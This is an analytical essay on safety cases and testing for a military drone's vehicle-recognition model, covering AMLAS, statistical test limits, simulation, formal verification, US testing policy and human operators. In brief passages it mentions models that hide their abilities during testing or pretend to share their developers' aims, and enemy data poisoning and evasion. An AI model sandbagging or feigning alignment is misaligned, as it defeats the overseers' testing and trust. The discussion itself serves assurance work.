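Choosing the share of civilian vehicles in the drone's training images is a safety decision. It becomes safety evidence only when the team can say which hazard it addresses and show what effect it had. Habli and colleagues give the example of a model trained to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can injure a patient, and the model recommended one in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. Researchers then changed the training objective to penalise sudden changes and gave the model information about how much each dose differed from the last. After retraining, the model recommended sudden changes in 8% of cases.

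A reviewer can follow this argument from the injury to the penalty to the result. The penalty would prove little on its own, because nobody can reliably predict how a model will respond to a change in its training. The result is only a partial success, since the model still makes sudden changes more than twice as often as clinicians do.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The sepsis researchers followed AMLAS, a University of York method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method has six stages that run alongside the model's development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument template.

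| Stage | Claim to support | What the drone's team would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment | The limits on wrong flags and missed vehicles come from hazards H1 and H2 |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements written for the model keep the intent of the allocated ones, and the model meets them | The 2% limit holds for each common civilian vehicle, at every permitted height and sun angle |
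| 3. Data | The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its settings and the development process suit the safety requirements | A log gives the reason for each choice, including the threshold for raising a flag |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs its developers did not use | Independent testers use images the developers have never seen |
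| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its allocated requirements inside the real system | The model passes again on the drone's own camera and computer, and the system monitors it in flight |

Much of the difficulty is in turning a safety requirement into something a model can be scored on. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop at stop signs. The car has to detect a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The engineers then replace all three requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. They require a score of at least 0.90 in fog, rain and glare as well as in clear weather.

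According to the paper, one threshold is rarely enough. In its example, a model could miss more signs and report fewer false ones without any change in its score, so the engineers would still have to prove that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements. For the drone, a single score would not show the trade-off between missed vehicles and wrong flags.

AMLAS also requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on one and use another to choose between candidate models. They must not see the third, the verification set, because developers who know which images a model will face can fix its failures on those images without fixing the general weakness. The people who collect the verification set should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, so the set may contain far more fog and half-hidden vehicles than the drone would normally encounter.

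Deploying a model can invalidate earlier test results. To fit a model onto a small onboard computer, engineers often store its weights less precisely, which can make it less accurate. The drone's team would therefore have to repeat its verification tests on the drone's hardware.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in a complete case. Other researchers have applied the method to a satellite that detects wildfires. These studies show that teams can carry out the process, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to define precise safety metrics and justify the data requirements on safety grounds, so a team could produce all 34 items without a good reason for setting a threshold at 0.90 rather than 0.95.

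### Placing the model in a whole-system case

AMLAS assumes that someone has already correctly worked out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. A companion method, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers that work. It starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and divides the argument between operation inside and outside the defined operating context.

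The team identifies hazardous scenarios inside that context and writes requirements and constraints to control them. It carries these through the design down to individual components, and applies AMLAS to any that use machine learning. The team also has to show that the system recognises the context's boundary, handles the transition across it and keeps risk to a minimum outside it. One example would be the drone's rule of blocking strike requests when the light falls below the limit.

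SACE covers only work done before deployment, deals with one autonomous system at a time, and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. The BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"), from Habli and colleagues, addresses part of that gap by placing an ethical argument above the system argument. The team must show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom are distributed fairly among everyone affected, and that no group bears risk without any benefit. A hospital can usually meet that condition, because the patient who runs the risk also gets the treatment. A team making an honest ethical argument for a weapon such as a drone would have to admit that people in a town behind the lines may gain nothing from it, unless it replaces a less accurate way of choosing targets.

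BIG has two modules below the system argument. One uses AMLAS and covers models trained for a specific purpose, and the other covers general-purpose models. A team can link the two when it builds a specialised model on top of a general one.

### Four tests for the drone's images

Images are relevant if they resemble the model's inputs in use. Hawkins and colleagues' rule for a car's camera excludes aerial views. The drone's team needs the opposite rule, because a roadside photograph of a tank shows its wheels and side armour, while the drone's camera mostly captures its roof.

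Completeness means that the images cover the conditions in the operating limits, including combinations of them. The number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 for 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction. If the drone's team lists 40 types of vehicle, three heights, four sun angles, three kinds of ground and four degrees of concealment, there are 5,760 combinations. The team probably can't collect images for every one, but it has to find the gaps and explain why each is acceptable.

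A data set is balanced if it contains enough examples of each class and of each condition that matters. The York guidance cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for both sexes. A drone data set with 10,000 lorries and a dozen horseboxes would have the same fault, and would provide little evidence that the 2% limit holds for each common vehicle, as required.

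The right balance between military and civilian vehicles is harder to judge. Equal numbers help the model learn both classes, but they also affect its confidence scores. Suppose the model gives a vehicle a 90% chance of being military, and this is correct for traffic that is half military, like its training images. In the town only one vehicle in a hundred is military, so the odds fall by a factor of 99, from 9 to 1 in favour to 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. An operator who sees "90%" on the screen will be badly misled unless the team corrects the score for local traffic.

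Accuracy mainly concerns labels. In one study of eye scans, a model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Label errors are especially dangerous when they appear in both training and verification images. If labellers consistently mark 3% of civilian vehicles as military, a model that copies their labels perfectly will score no errors in the test but still flag 3% of civilian vehicles, which breaks the limit in G4.

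### Where military data fall short

The drone's team can photograph its own army's lorries freely, but it can't arrange to photograph a new enemy missile launcher from above at four different sun angles. If intelligence staff could supply 60 real images of the launcher from above, they would cover fewer than half of the 144 combinations, even if each image showed a different one. The team also has to divide the images, perhaps using 40 for training and 20 for verification, and 20 images are weak statistical evidence about a 5% miss rate.

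Developers can rotate, relight and blur 60 images of launchers to make 6,000, but the new images would still show the same few launchers in the same few fields. If altered copies of one photograph end up in both the training and verification sets, the test will partly measure how well the model has memorised that photograph.

Synthetic images are the usual substitute for real ones. The York guidance allows them where real images are too dangerous, expensive or difficult to collect, provided the team records the simulator's settings and shows that the differences from reality do not matter for safety. If most of the launchers come from a simulator and most of the lorries from a camera, the model may learn to tell computer graphics from photographs instead of launchers from lorries. It would then do very well on a test set with the same mixture but miss real launchers. The team can reduce this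 risk by also generating synthetic lorries and by keeping synthetic images out of the main verification test.

Showing that the simulator is good enough is harder. The team needs real images of the launcher to check the synthetic ones, but it is using synthetic images because it has so few real ones. It could instead simulate a friendly launcher of similar construction, compare the results with photographs, which are plentiful, and argue that the findings also apply to the enemy launcher. This would be reasonable evidence that the simulator reproduces paint, shadows and metal surfaces accurately, but much weaker evidence that it reproduces how the enemy hides its launchers.

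Secrecy weakens the record even when good images exist. An intelligence agency may let a few cleared engineers train on its images without letting them record where or when each image was taken. A reviewer then can't tell whether 500 images show 500 vehicles or one vehicle 500 times. The ministry could appoint a cleared assessor to check the data and report the result to the duty holder, although everyone else would have to trust the assessor. One advantage of secrecy is that a classified verification set that never leaves the force is well hidden from the model's developers.

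Training data cannot show how vehicles will look in a future war. Exercises produce images of clean vehicles driven by friendly crews, whereas crews under fire weld on cages, pile up branches and drive damaged vehicles through smoke. A completeness check can find missing combinations only of conditions that someone has listed, so it could not have identified the lack of roof cage images before crews began fitting the cages. The safety case should therefore list "vehicles look much as they did in the training images" as an assumption.

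### Buying a general-purpose model

Suppose the ministry replaces the drone's specialised model with a general-purpose one it has bought, which can answer questions about any image, and the team tells it to flag military vehicles. The new model may perform better, particularly on vehicles for which the team had few pictures, but much of the AMLAS record no longer exists or belongs to the supplier.

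The team can still complete scoping and requirements, since these concern the drone's mission. It can't show that the training data were relevant or balanced if the supplier won't disclose them. It also can't safely use public photographs for verification, because the model may have trained on them. The supplier may hold a development log, but the log will record choices made for millions of other users and is unlikely to show why the model confuses horseboxes with launchers.

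Full disclosure would not solve the separate problem of the lack of a defined use. Habli and colleagues point out that developers rarely specify the intended context of general-purpose models, but a safety claim makes sense only in a context. They suggest that suppliers provide confidence that a model lacks behaviours that would be troubling in any context, such as hiding its abilities during testing, and that the safety risk be assessed once the use is known. Under this division, the supplier's evidence may help the drone's team but can't replace the team's own hazard analysis.

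Access also affects what the buyer can test. If the team has a copy of the weights, it can keep the version fixed, run it on the drone's hardware and examine its confidence scores. A team that can only use the model through the supplier's servers may see only the answers, and the supplier may change the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives such outside updates as a reason older safety-case methods fail for AI, because the owner can no longer assume that the approved version is the one in use.

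Running a copy of the model on a classified network prevents unannounced updates, but the supplier can no longer see how people use it. Any part of the supplier's safety argument that relies on watching for misuse or unexpected behaviour therefore stops applying. The supplier also won't hear about the failures the force discovers. The force has to take over the monitoring, probably with fewer specialists who understand the model.

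The Ministry of Defence has started to ask for some of the missing information. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* reports that the Defence AI Centre's handbook provides templates for "model cards", which describe a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and also calls for data cards and system cards. These cards would help a buyer decide what to test. But they are summaries written by the seller, and a line such as "trained on diverse public images" would not let a reviewer check any of the four data properties.

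### Safety cases for frontier AI

Some suppliers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write their own safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the published proposals for focusing on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that such a case shows only that the developer found nothing wrong in testing. They compare this with aerospace, where engineers test a product but also rely on design decisions that made failure less likely.

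Their main target is a 2024 framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, which offers four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model can't cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model behaves well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built on this framework with a template for showing that a model can't significantly help with cyberattacks, and a sketch of a case based on controls. The proposal by Buhl and colleagues covers a broader range of harms and briefly discusses earlier and later stages.

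The critique is partly convincing. A developer chooses the training data and methods, so it should be able to say which choices reduce which hazards. Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They list controls for each during development, deployment and later use. For the weapons hazard, they trace the model's knowledge to its training data, add training to make it refuse harmful requests, and ask a named person to accept the remaining risk. Their evidence comes from published research, so the sketch doesn't show whether a company's internal records would support such a case.

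The comparison with aerospace also has limits, because an engineer can usually explain why a thicker fan blade survives a bird strike, whereas Lee and colleagues observe that developers discover the abilities of large models after training. Evidence from development is therefore weaker for these models than for engines, and the safety argument has to rely more on testing the finished product. In the sepsis example, too, the reason for the penalty was clear beforehand, but only a new test showed how well the penalty had worked.

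Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because it splits up decisions that affect one another. Nuclear operators write separate safety cases for different stages and keep the decisions connected by carrying unresolved problems forward. The objection would be fair only if a developer closed the pretraining case and ignored it afterwards. Not every company ignores development, either. According to Habli and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework considers safety cases during development as well as before and after deployment.

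For a military buyer, the choice of harms matters more than the choice of stage. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. A strike on a family car falls far below that, and proof that the drone's model can't help anyone build a bioweapon would not support G2.

#### The CSIRO templates

Lee and colleagues, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, propose reusable templates that could cover such ordinary uses. They classify claims, supporting arguments and evidence, which they divide into seven families, including experiments, expert judgement and records from operation. They also give patterns for four recurring problems: discovering a model's abilities through testing, judging risk when there is no agreed right answer, keeping a safety case up to date as the model changes, and deciding whether a risk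 crosses a threshold.

The pattern for judging risk when there is no right answer compares the AI system with whatever it would replace. This would suit a decision-support system that ranks targets, although, according to the paper, nobody may ever have formally certified the system being replaced. The case study is a government tool for evaluating tenders. Officials can rerun a tender, so the example offers little guidance on errors that kill people before anyone notices them.

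Templates can save a small defence team from starting from scratch. Paterson and colleagues, who use templates themselves, warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion that safety-case arguments should become fixed standards. A template is safest when it requires the author to supply local facts. A template for the drone might require a figure for flags per hour alongside the claim that "operators check every flag".

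### What the development record can support

A development record is good evidence of how developers made a model and which weaknesses they knew about, but claims about what happens after the model flags something need evidence from the people and equipment around it.

| Claim about the drone | Specialised model built for the ministry | Bought general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The training images suit the drone's height, camera and terrain | The data record can support this | The team can show it only for images it adds itself |
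| The developers never saw the verification images | Access records can support this | The team can show it if the images have never left the force |
| Someone chose the balance between misses and wrong flags deliberately | The development log can support this | The team can show it if the supplier lets it adjust a threshold |
| G4: the model wrongly flags no more than 2% of civilian vehicles | The record helps, but the claim needs tests on the drone | The claim rests almost entirely on the buyer's tests of that version |
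| G5: operators reject nearly all wrong flags | Needs operator trials | Needs new trials, because the model may make different mistakes |
| G3: missed vehicles do not leave troops without warning | Needs evidence about patrols and their other sources of warning | Needs the same evidence |
| G2: wrong flags very rarely lead to a strike | Needs evidence from the model, operators, orders and place of use together | Needs the same evidence, with less support from the model's record |

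If a buyer with little development evidence knows less about a model's errors, it also knows less about which errors to train operators to catch. Relying more on operators to compensate would therefore be a mistake. For example, if the supplier can't say whether its model makes errors on horseboxes, the force has to find out before it can put horseboxes in the simulator.

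## What testing can and cannot show

A military force can test a model on photographs of horseboxes and count the mistakes without knowing anything about how the supplier built it. For a bought-in model, there may be little other evidence. The conclusions the force can draw depend on how many trials the testers run and how they choose them.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the drone's team shows the model 300 civilian ambulances and it flags none of them. The model may never flag ambulances, or it may flag them so rarely that 300 trials happened to miss it. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of ambulances, the chance of *n* trials without a wrong flag is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest *p* they can't rule out satisfies

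(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the ambulances it gives 3/300, so the test shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The "95% confidence" in such a bound describes the method, meaning that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would show no failures.

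| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Where the drone's safety case might need it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | Missed launchers |
| 2% | 149 | Wrong flags on one type of civilian vehicle |
| 1% | 299 | Wrong flags on ambulances |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | A stricter limit for ambulances |
| 1 in 2,900 | about 8,700 | Wrong flags that get past the operators in the town |
| 1 in a billion per hour | about 3 billion hours | Flight software whose failure would be catastrophic |

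The 20 real images of an enemy launcher that the team held back for verification are too few to support even the first row. If the model finds the launcher in all 20, its miss rate could be as high as 14%. The figure of 1 in 2,900 comes from applying the nuclear regulator's upper risk limit to the town. The model produces about twenty wrong flags a day there, so collecting the 8,700 needed to support that figure would take more than 14 months, and the operators would have to reject every one. Testing against the regulator's lower limit would take about 120 years.

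If the system makes one wrong flag during the test, the team needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The team also has to set the length of the test beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the figures look good will eventually get good figures by luck. If the developers retrain the model to remove the failure, they have a different model and must start the count again.

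G4, the claim that the model wrongly flags no more than 2% of civilian vehicles, needs a test that allows for some failures. Suppose the team tests the model on 1,000 civilian vehicles and it wrongly flags 20. The measured rate is exactly 2%, but the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the result doesn't establish G4. The team could show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% only if the model wrongly flagged no more than 12 of the 1,000 vehicles. The developers must therefore aim for an error rate clearly below the required 2%.

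The requirement for hazard H1 is harder still, because it applies the 2% limit to each common type of civilian vehicle. For 25 types, the team needs at least 149 images of each, or 3,725 in total, with no failures. Even then, each test has a 5% chance of passing a type whose true rate is just over the limit. If all 25 types were just over the limit, about one would probably pass.

### Independent trials, realistic conditions and an enemy

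The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not help predict the next. Three hundred images of ambulances may come from six ambulances, each filmed for a few seconds. If the model handles the first frame of an ambulance correctly, it will probably handle the next forty too, so the evidence is closer to that from six trials than from 300. Six trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

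The rule also assumes that testers draw their trials from the conditions of real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that testing in one environment could not predict reliability in another. They were writing about conventional software, but learned models have the same problem. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) warn in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that future data will resemble past data. They consider this especially risky for government systems in contested environments.

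An enemy who adapts breaks the assumptions that test conditions match field conditions and that failures are independent. Suppose one camouflage pattern in a thousand hides a launcher from the model. A test with 300 randomly chosen patterns has a 74% chance of missing it. Enemy crews try different patterns and copy those on the launchers that survive, so the rare pattern may cover most launchers a month later. The failures also aren't independent, because every drone runs the same model and the same pattern hides a launcher from all of them.

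Extra random trials can't correct this, since 3/*n* describes only the mix of patterns that the testers used. The team can instead pay people to look for patterns that fool the model. If they find one in an afternoon, that is strong evidence against the model. A month without finding any shows something about how hard the search is, but it doesn't give the team a failure rate for the safety case. A careful safety case would quote the 3/*n* bound only for conditions that no enemy controls, such as encounters with ordinary ambulances, and treat deception as a separate claim.

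### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic limits on proving very high reliability. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers with one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

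Fixing faults as testing finds them brings diminishing returns, because testers find the common faults first. Each rarer fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failure fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

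A third hope is redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the versions failed independently, each once in a million runs, this would happen about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, ran a million inputs through 27 versions of one program and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never meet tend to fail on the same ones.

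The drone's team would face this problem if it bought a second model and flagged a vehicle only when both models agreed. If each model wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only 0.04% of civilian vehicles. But if one civilian vehicle in a hundred is a horsebox and both models flag every horsebox, both would wrongly flag at least 1%, or 25 times as many. The second model would still halve the errors, but the team has to measure the shared errors directly because it can't calculate them from the separate rates.

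*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, recommends statistical testing but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the software's surroundings so that it does not need to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance of the time, under which safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and separate safety mechanisms provided any further reliability needed.

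These limits matter less for the drone's model than for its flight software. A 2% error rate is far from ultra-high reliability, and a well-funded team could photograph several thousand vehicles to test it. It is harder to know whether those photographs resemble the vehicles the model will see in a war. An autonomous weapon would have both problems, because its model would need a far lower error rate if no operator were there to reject wrong flags.

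### What prior evidence can recover

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian statistics takes into account what the team knew before the test. Analysts express their earlier belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then update it with the test results. They can then state the probability that the rate is below some limit, which is usually what a decision-maker wants to know.

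Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple result for software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure. If the analysts start from one mathematical version of complete ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further *t* hours without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. Prior evidence can improve these odds. In the simplest version of the model, it counts as *b* extra hours without failure, added to the hours tested, *t*₀. This is useful when *b* is modest and well founded. But analysts who want an even chance of a million hours without failure, and can test for only 1,000, need a prior worth 999,000 hours, so almost all of their confidence would come from what they believed before testing.

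A developer's good record gives less assurance than one might expect. If a method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, and the analysts began with no view about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three successful models in a row, the drone's developers would have an 80% chance of success with the fourth, provided that project resembles the first three.

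In the ambulance example, suppose the team has tested an earlier version of the model and studied its errors. It is 90% sure that the new version wrongly flags only 1 ambulance in 10,000, and sees a 10% chance that a training fault has raised the rate to 1 in 100. After 300 clean trials, its confidence in the good version rises to 99.4%. This is a much stronger conclusion than "below 1%", partly because the trials nearly ruled out the fault. But if the suspected fault would raise the rate only to 1 in 1,000, the same 300 trials increase the team's confidence only from 90% to 92%.

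Bayesian methods help most when the team can name a specific fault that would show up often in tests. They help least with moderate faults and faults that nobody has thought of. A team under pressure can also abuse the prior by choosing a more optimistic one. A reviewer should therefore ask for the result under a sceptical prior as well, and treat a large gap between the two results as a sign that the tests have contributed little.

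### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce a million ambulances overnight, in weather that testers might wait months to see. The US Army's test command has already built digital models of its vehicle ranges, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Command officials said they could run far more tests on the models than on the real ranges and could vary the weather.

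If the drone's model flags none of a million simulated ambulances, the rule of three puts the rate at which it flags them below 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. Whether that bound applies to real ambulances depends on how closely the simulator matches reality, which only real tests can check. A team with 300 real trials and a million simulated ones has good reason to be more confident than a team with only the real trials, but it can't add the two counts together.

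The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cautions that testers can't properly validate a simulator for conditions in which they have no live results, as with the drone's synthetic launchers. It also warns that simulators may leave out rare events that nobody anticipated, and that building and validating one can be slow and expensive. It suggests using a series of simulators, so that testers can check the assumptions of faster ones against slower, more realistic ones.

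Simulation is more convincing for finding failures than for proving there are none. The guidebook describes research that models how a system's performance varies with the test scenario, so testers can focus on the most important kinds of scenario. The drone's team might simulate 100,000 scenes, find that wrong flags cluster around horseboxes at low sun angles, and then photograph 200 real horseboxes at those angles. If the model fails on the photographs too, the simulator has saved months of searching; otherwise, the team has learned that it simulates horseboxes or low sun incorrectly.

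### What formal verification can prove about a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property for every input in a defined set, whereas a test checks one input at a time. For image models, the most common property is robustness to small changes. For example, a proof might establish that a model will not flag a particular photograph of a lorry even if the brightness of any combination of its pixels changes by up to 2%. Testing could not establish this because there are far too many combinations to try.

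The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the network. In a common design, each neuron is either on or off, depending on its input, and the network's formula changes whenever a neuron switches. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by proving that whole groups can't occur or can't affect the result. The DoD guidebook cites Neurify, a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. Later tools can handle much larger image networks, but they mainly check the effects of very small changes to particular images. Vision models can have hundreds of millions of parameters and language models billions, according to the guidebook.

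Even with a faster tool, someone would still have to write the property down mathematically. Nobody can do this for "the model never flags an ambulance", because nobody has a formula that picks out all images of ambulances. If someone had one, there would be little need for a trained model. Robustness is a much weaker claim. Mud on the windscreen or a new viewing angle changes thousands of pixels by far more than 2%, and a model that mistakes a horsebox for a launcher may keep making that mistake when the pixels change slightly, and so count as robust. Each proof also covers only one photograph and small variations of it. A team that proves robustness for 1,000 photographs still needs a statistical argument about the next one, and the rule of three applies again.

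Littlewood and Strigini also warn that any proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the real ones. For example, proofs about neural networks often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. If engineers store the weights less precisely to fit the model onto the drone's computer, a proof about the original may no longer hold.

Formal methods are more useful for the ordinary software around the model. Under the requirement for hazard H6, the system must not send a position to an artillery unit until an operator has confirmed the flag. Engineers can state this exactly and use model checking to examine every possible order of events, including a confirmation that arrives just as the radio link fails. This would provide much better evidence than a few hundred trials, but it would not rule out an operator reading out an unconfirmed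 position over the radio.

### How the United States tests military AI

GAO divides American weapons testing into three kinds by purpose. In developmental testing, contractors and the government look for design problems before initial production or deployment. In operational testing, the government checks whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions before full-rate production. In live-fire testing, the government examines how lethal a combat-configured system is and how well it survives attack. Testers can combine developmental and operational testing to find problems while they are still cheap to fix.

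The DoD guidebook for developmental testing accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in the input can alter the output, there are too many possible inputs, and developers change the model too often. These problems make it hard to generalise from any particular test. The guidebook's main remedy is to involve testers from the start, while developers are still choosing data and requirements. The DoD has also issued a companion guidebook for autonomous systems (DoD, 2025), but neither guidebook is binding.

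DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, contains the current rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI. It requires four sets of data (DoD, 2024). Three match the AMLAS sets for training, tuning and independent verification. The fourth is a test set that developers share with the testers so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers withhold the independent set from the developers and may enlarge it over time. It must share no examples with the other sets, represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

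A secret test set works well against developers tuning a model to the test, but it does less to make the test realistic. The manual tells testers to base the set on existing scenarios, such as those from defence planning, and allows it to consist of synthetic data. A set built from planning scenarios will cover the war that planners expected, which may not be the one that occurs. Test agencies must define what counts as an adequate test, for instance by measuring how closely the data match the operational environment. But the manual sets no minimum number of trials, so one agency could accept a test with 300 ambulances and another a test with 3,000.

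The manual requires operational testers to examine the whole system, not just its model's accuracy, including whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise when it misbehaves. Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself, such as data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the data developers use, and evasion, in which an enemy deceives the finished model. Testing also continues after fielding. For the drone, an evasion test might give soldiers a week to hide a launcher from the model using nets and paint. This would be closer to what a real enemy would do than any random sample, although the soldiers would probably have less time and motivation than an enemy.

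The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. It would cover the drone's original model, because that model learned from labelled images, but not a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, even if it did the same job on the same drone.

GAO's December 2025 report on weapon testing in general compared the department's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, give them digital twins (virtual copies of the product), test in repeated cycles and ask users for feedback throughout. The department's policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but its policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO found no evidence of the practices in the eight programmes it reviewed. Air Force test officials said that testers had traditionally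 withheld their findings until the final report was signed, which delayed fixes. If developers retrain an AI model every month, such a report could describe an outdated version.

GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted seven in full and five in part. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, a Military.com article, reports that the Navy rejected the remaining one, which was that its test plans should set out how to obtain continuing feedback from users. This is a serious omission for an AI system, because operators are often the first to notice that a model keeps flagging the wrong vehicles.

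### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee operational testing independently of the programmes that build weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. He expected to save $300 million a year and field weapons faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

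GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists civilian positions by unit, which add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126 positions, 106 of them filled. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had been cancelled or merged, so not all of the fall reflects weaker oversight.

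Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A stopped support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. It did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a flaw the office would have caught before the cuts. The staff who warned of the risk had also just lost most of their colleagues. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the official performing the director's duties wrote that the office had continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing.

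The loss of expertise may matter more for AI than for other weapons. A generalist can see from a test report that the drone's model flagged none of 300 ambulances. Discovering that all 300 images came from the same six vehicles takes time, access to the data and some knowledge of machine learning.

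## Human operators as a safeguard

When tests can't show that a model errs rarely enough, a project can still argue that a person will catch the remaining errors. In the drone's safety case, this is claim G5, that operators recognise and reject nearly all wrong flags. Commanders make the same argument for much larger systems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that his command uses AI in its war with Iran but said that humans make the final decisions to strike. This describes a procedure, and to use it as a safety claim, someone has to measure how often the humans stop a bad strike.

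### What an operator needs to catch an error

Operators need enough time to check each flag. The drone's team assumed 90 seconds per flag and set a limit of 30 flags an hour, which takes 45 minutes of each hour. A commander in a hurry can cut the 90 seconds to ten without changing the software. Responsible Statecraft, citing +972 Magazine, reported that approvals of AI-suggested targets in Gaza took only a few seconds. In that time, an operator can confirm that the box on the screen contains a vehicle, but probably can't tell whose it is.

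Operators also need information that the model didn't have. The drone's operator watches the same video as the model, so haze that hides the windows of a horsebox hides them from both. A patrol's radio report or a second camera angle would give the operator a separate reason to doubt the model's output.

Operators need competence specific to their task, which is one reason JSP 936 includes human-factors duties. An operator who can name every tank in a recognition manual may never have seen a horsebox from 500 metres up, and may not know that the model misclassifies horseboxes as launchers.

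An operator's authority to reject an AI system's output is harder to establish in an army than in a hospital. A corporal who rejects a target the system has flagged may be contradicting a major who wants the strike. Orders could state that a rejection stands unless a named officer overrides it on the record, but the corporal also has to believe that rejecting targets won't damage their career.

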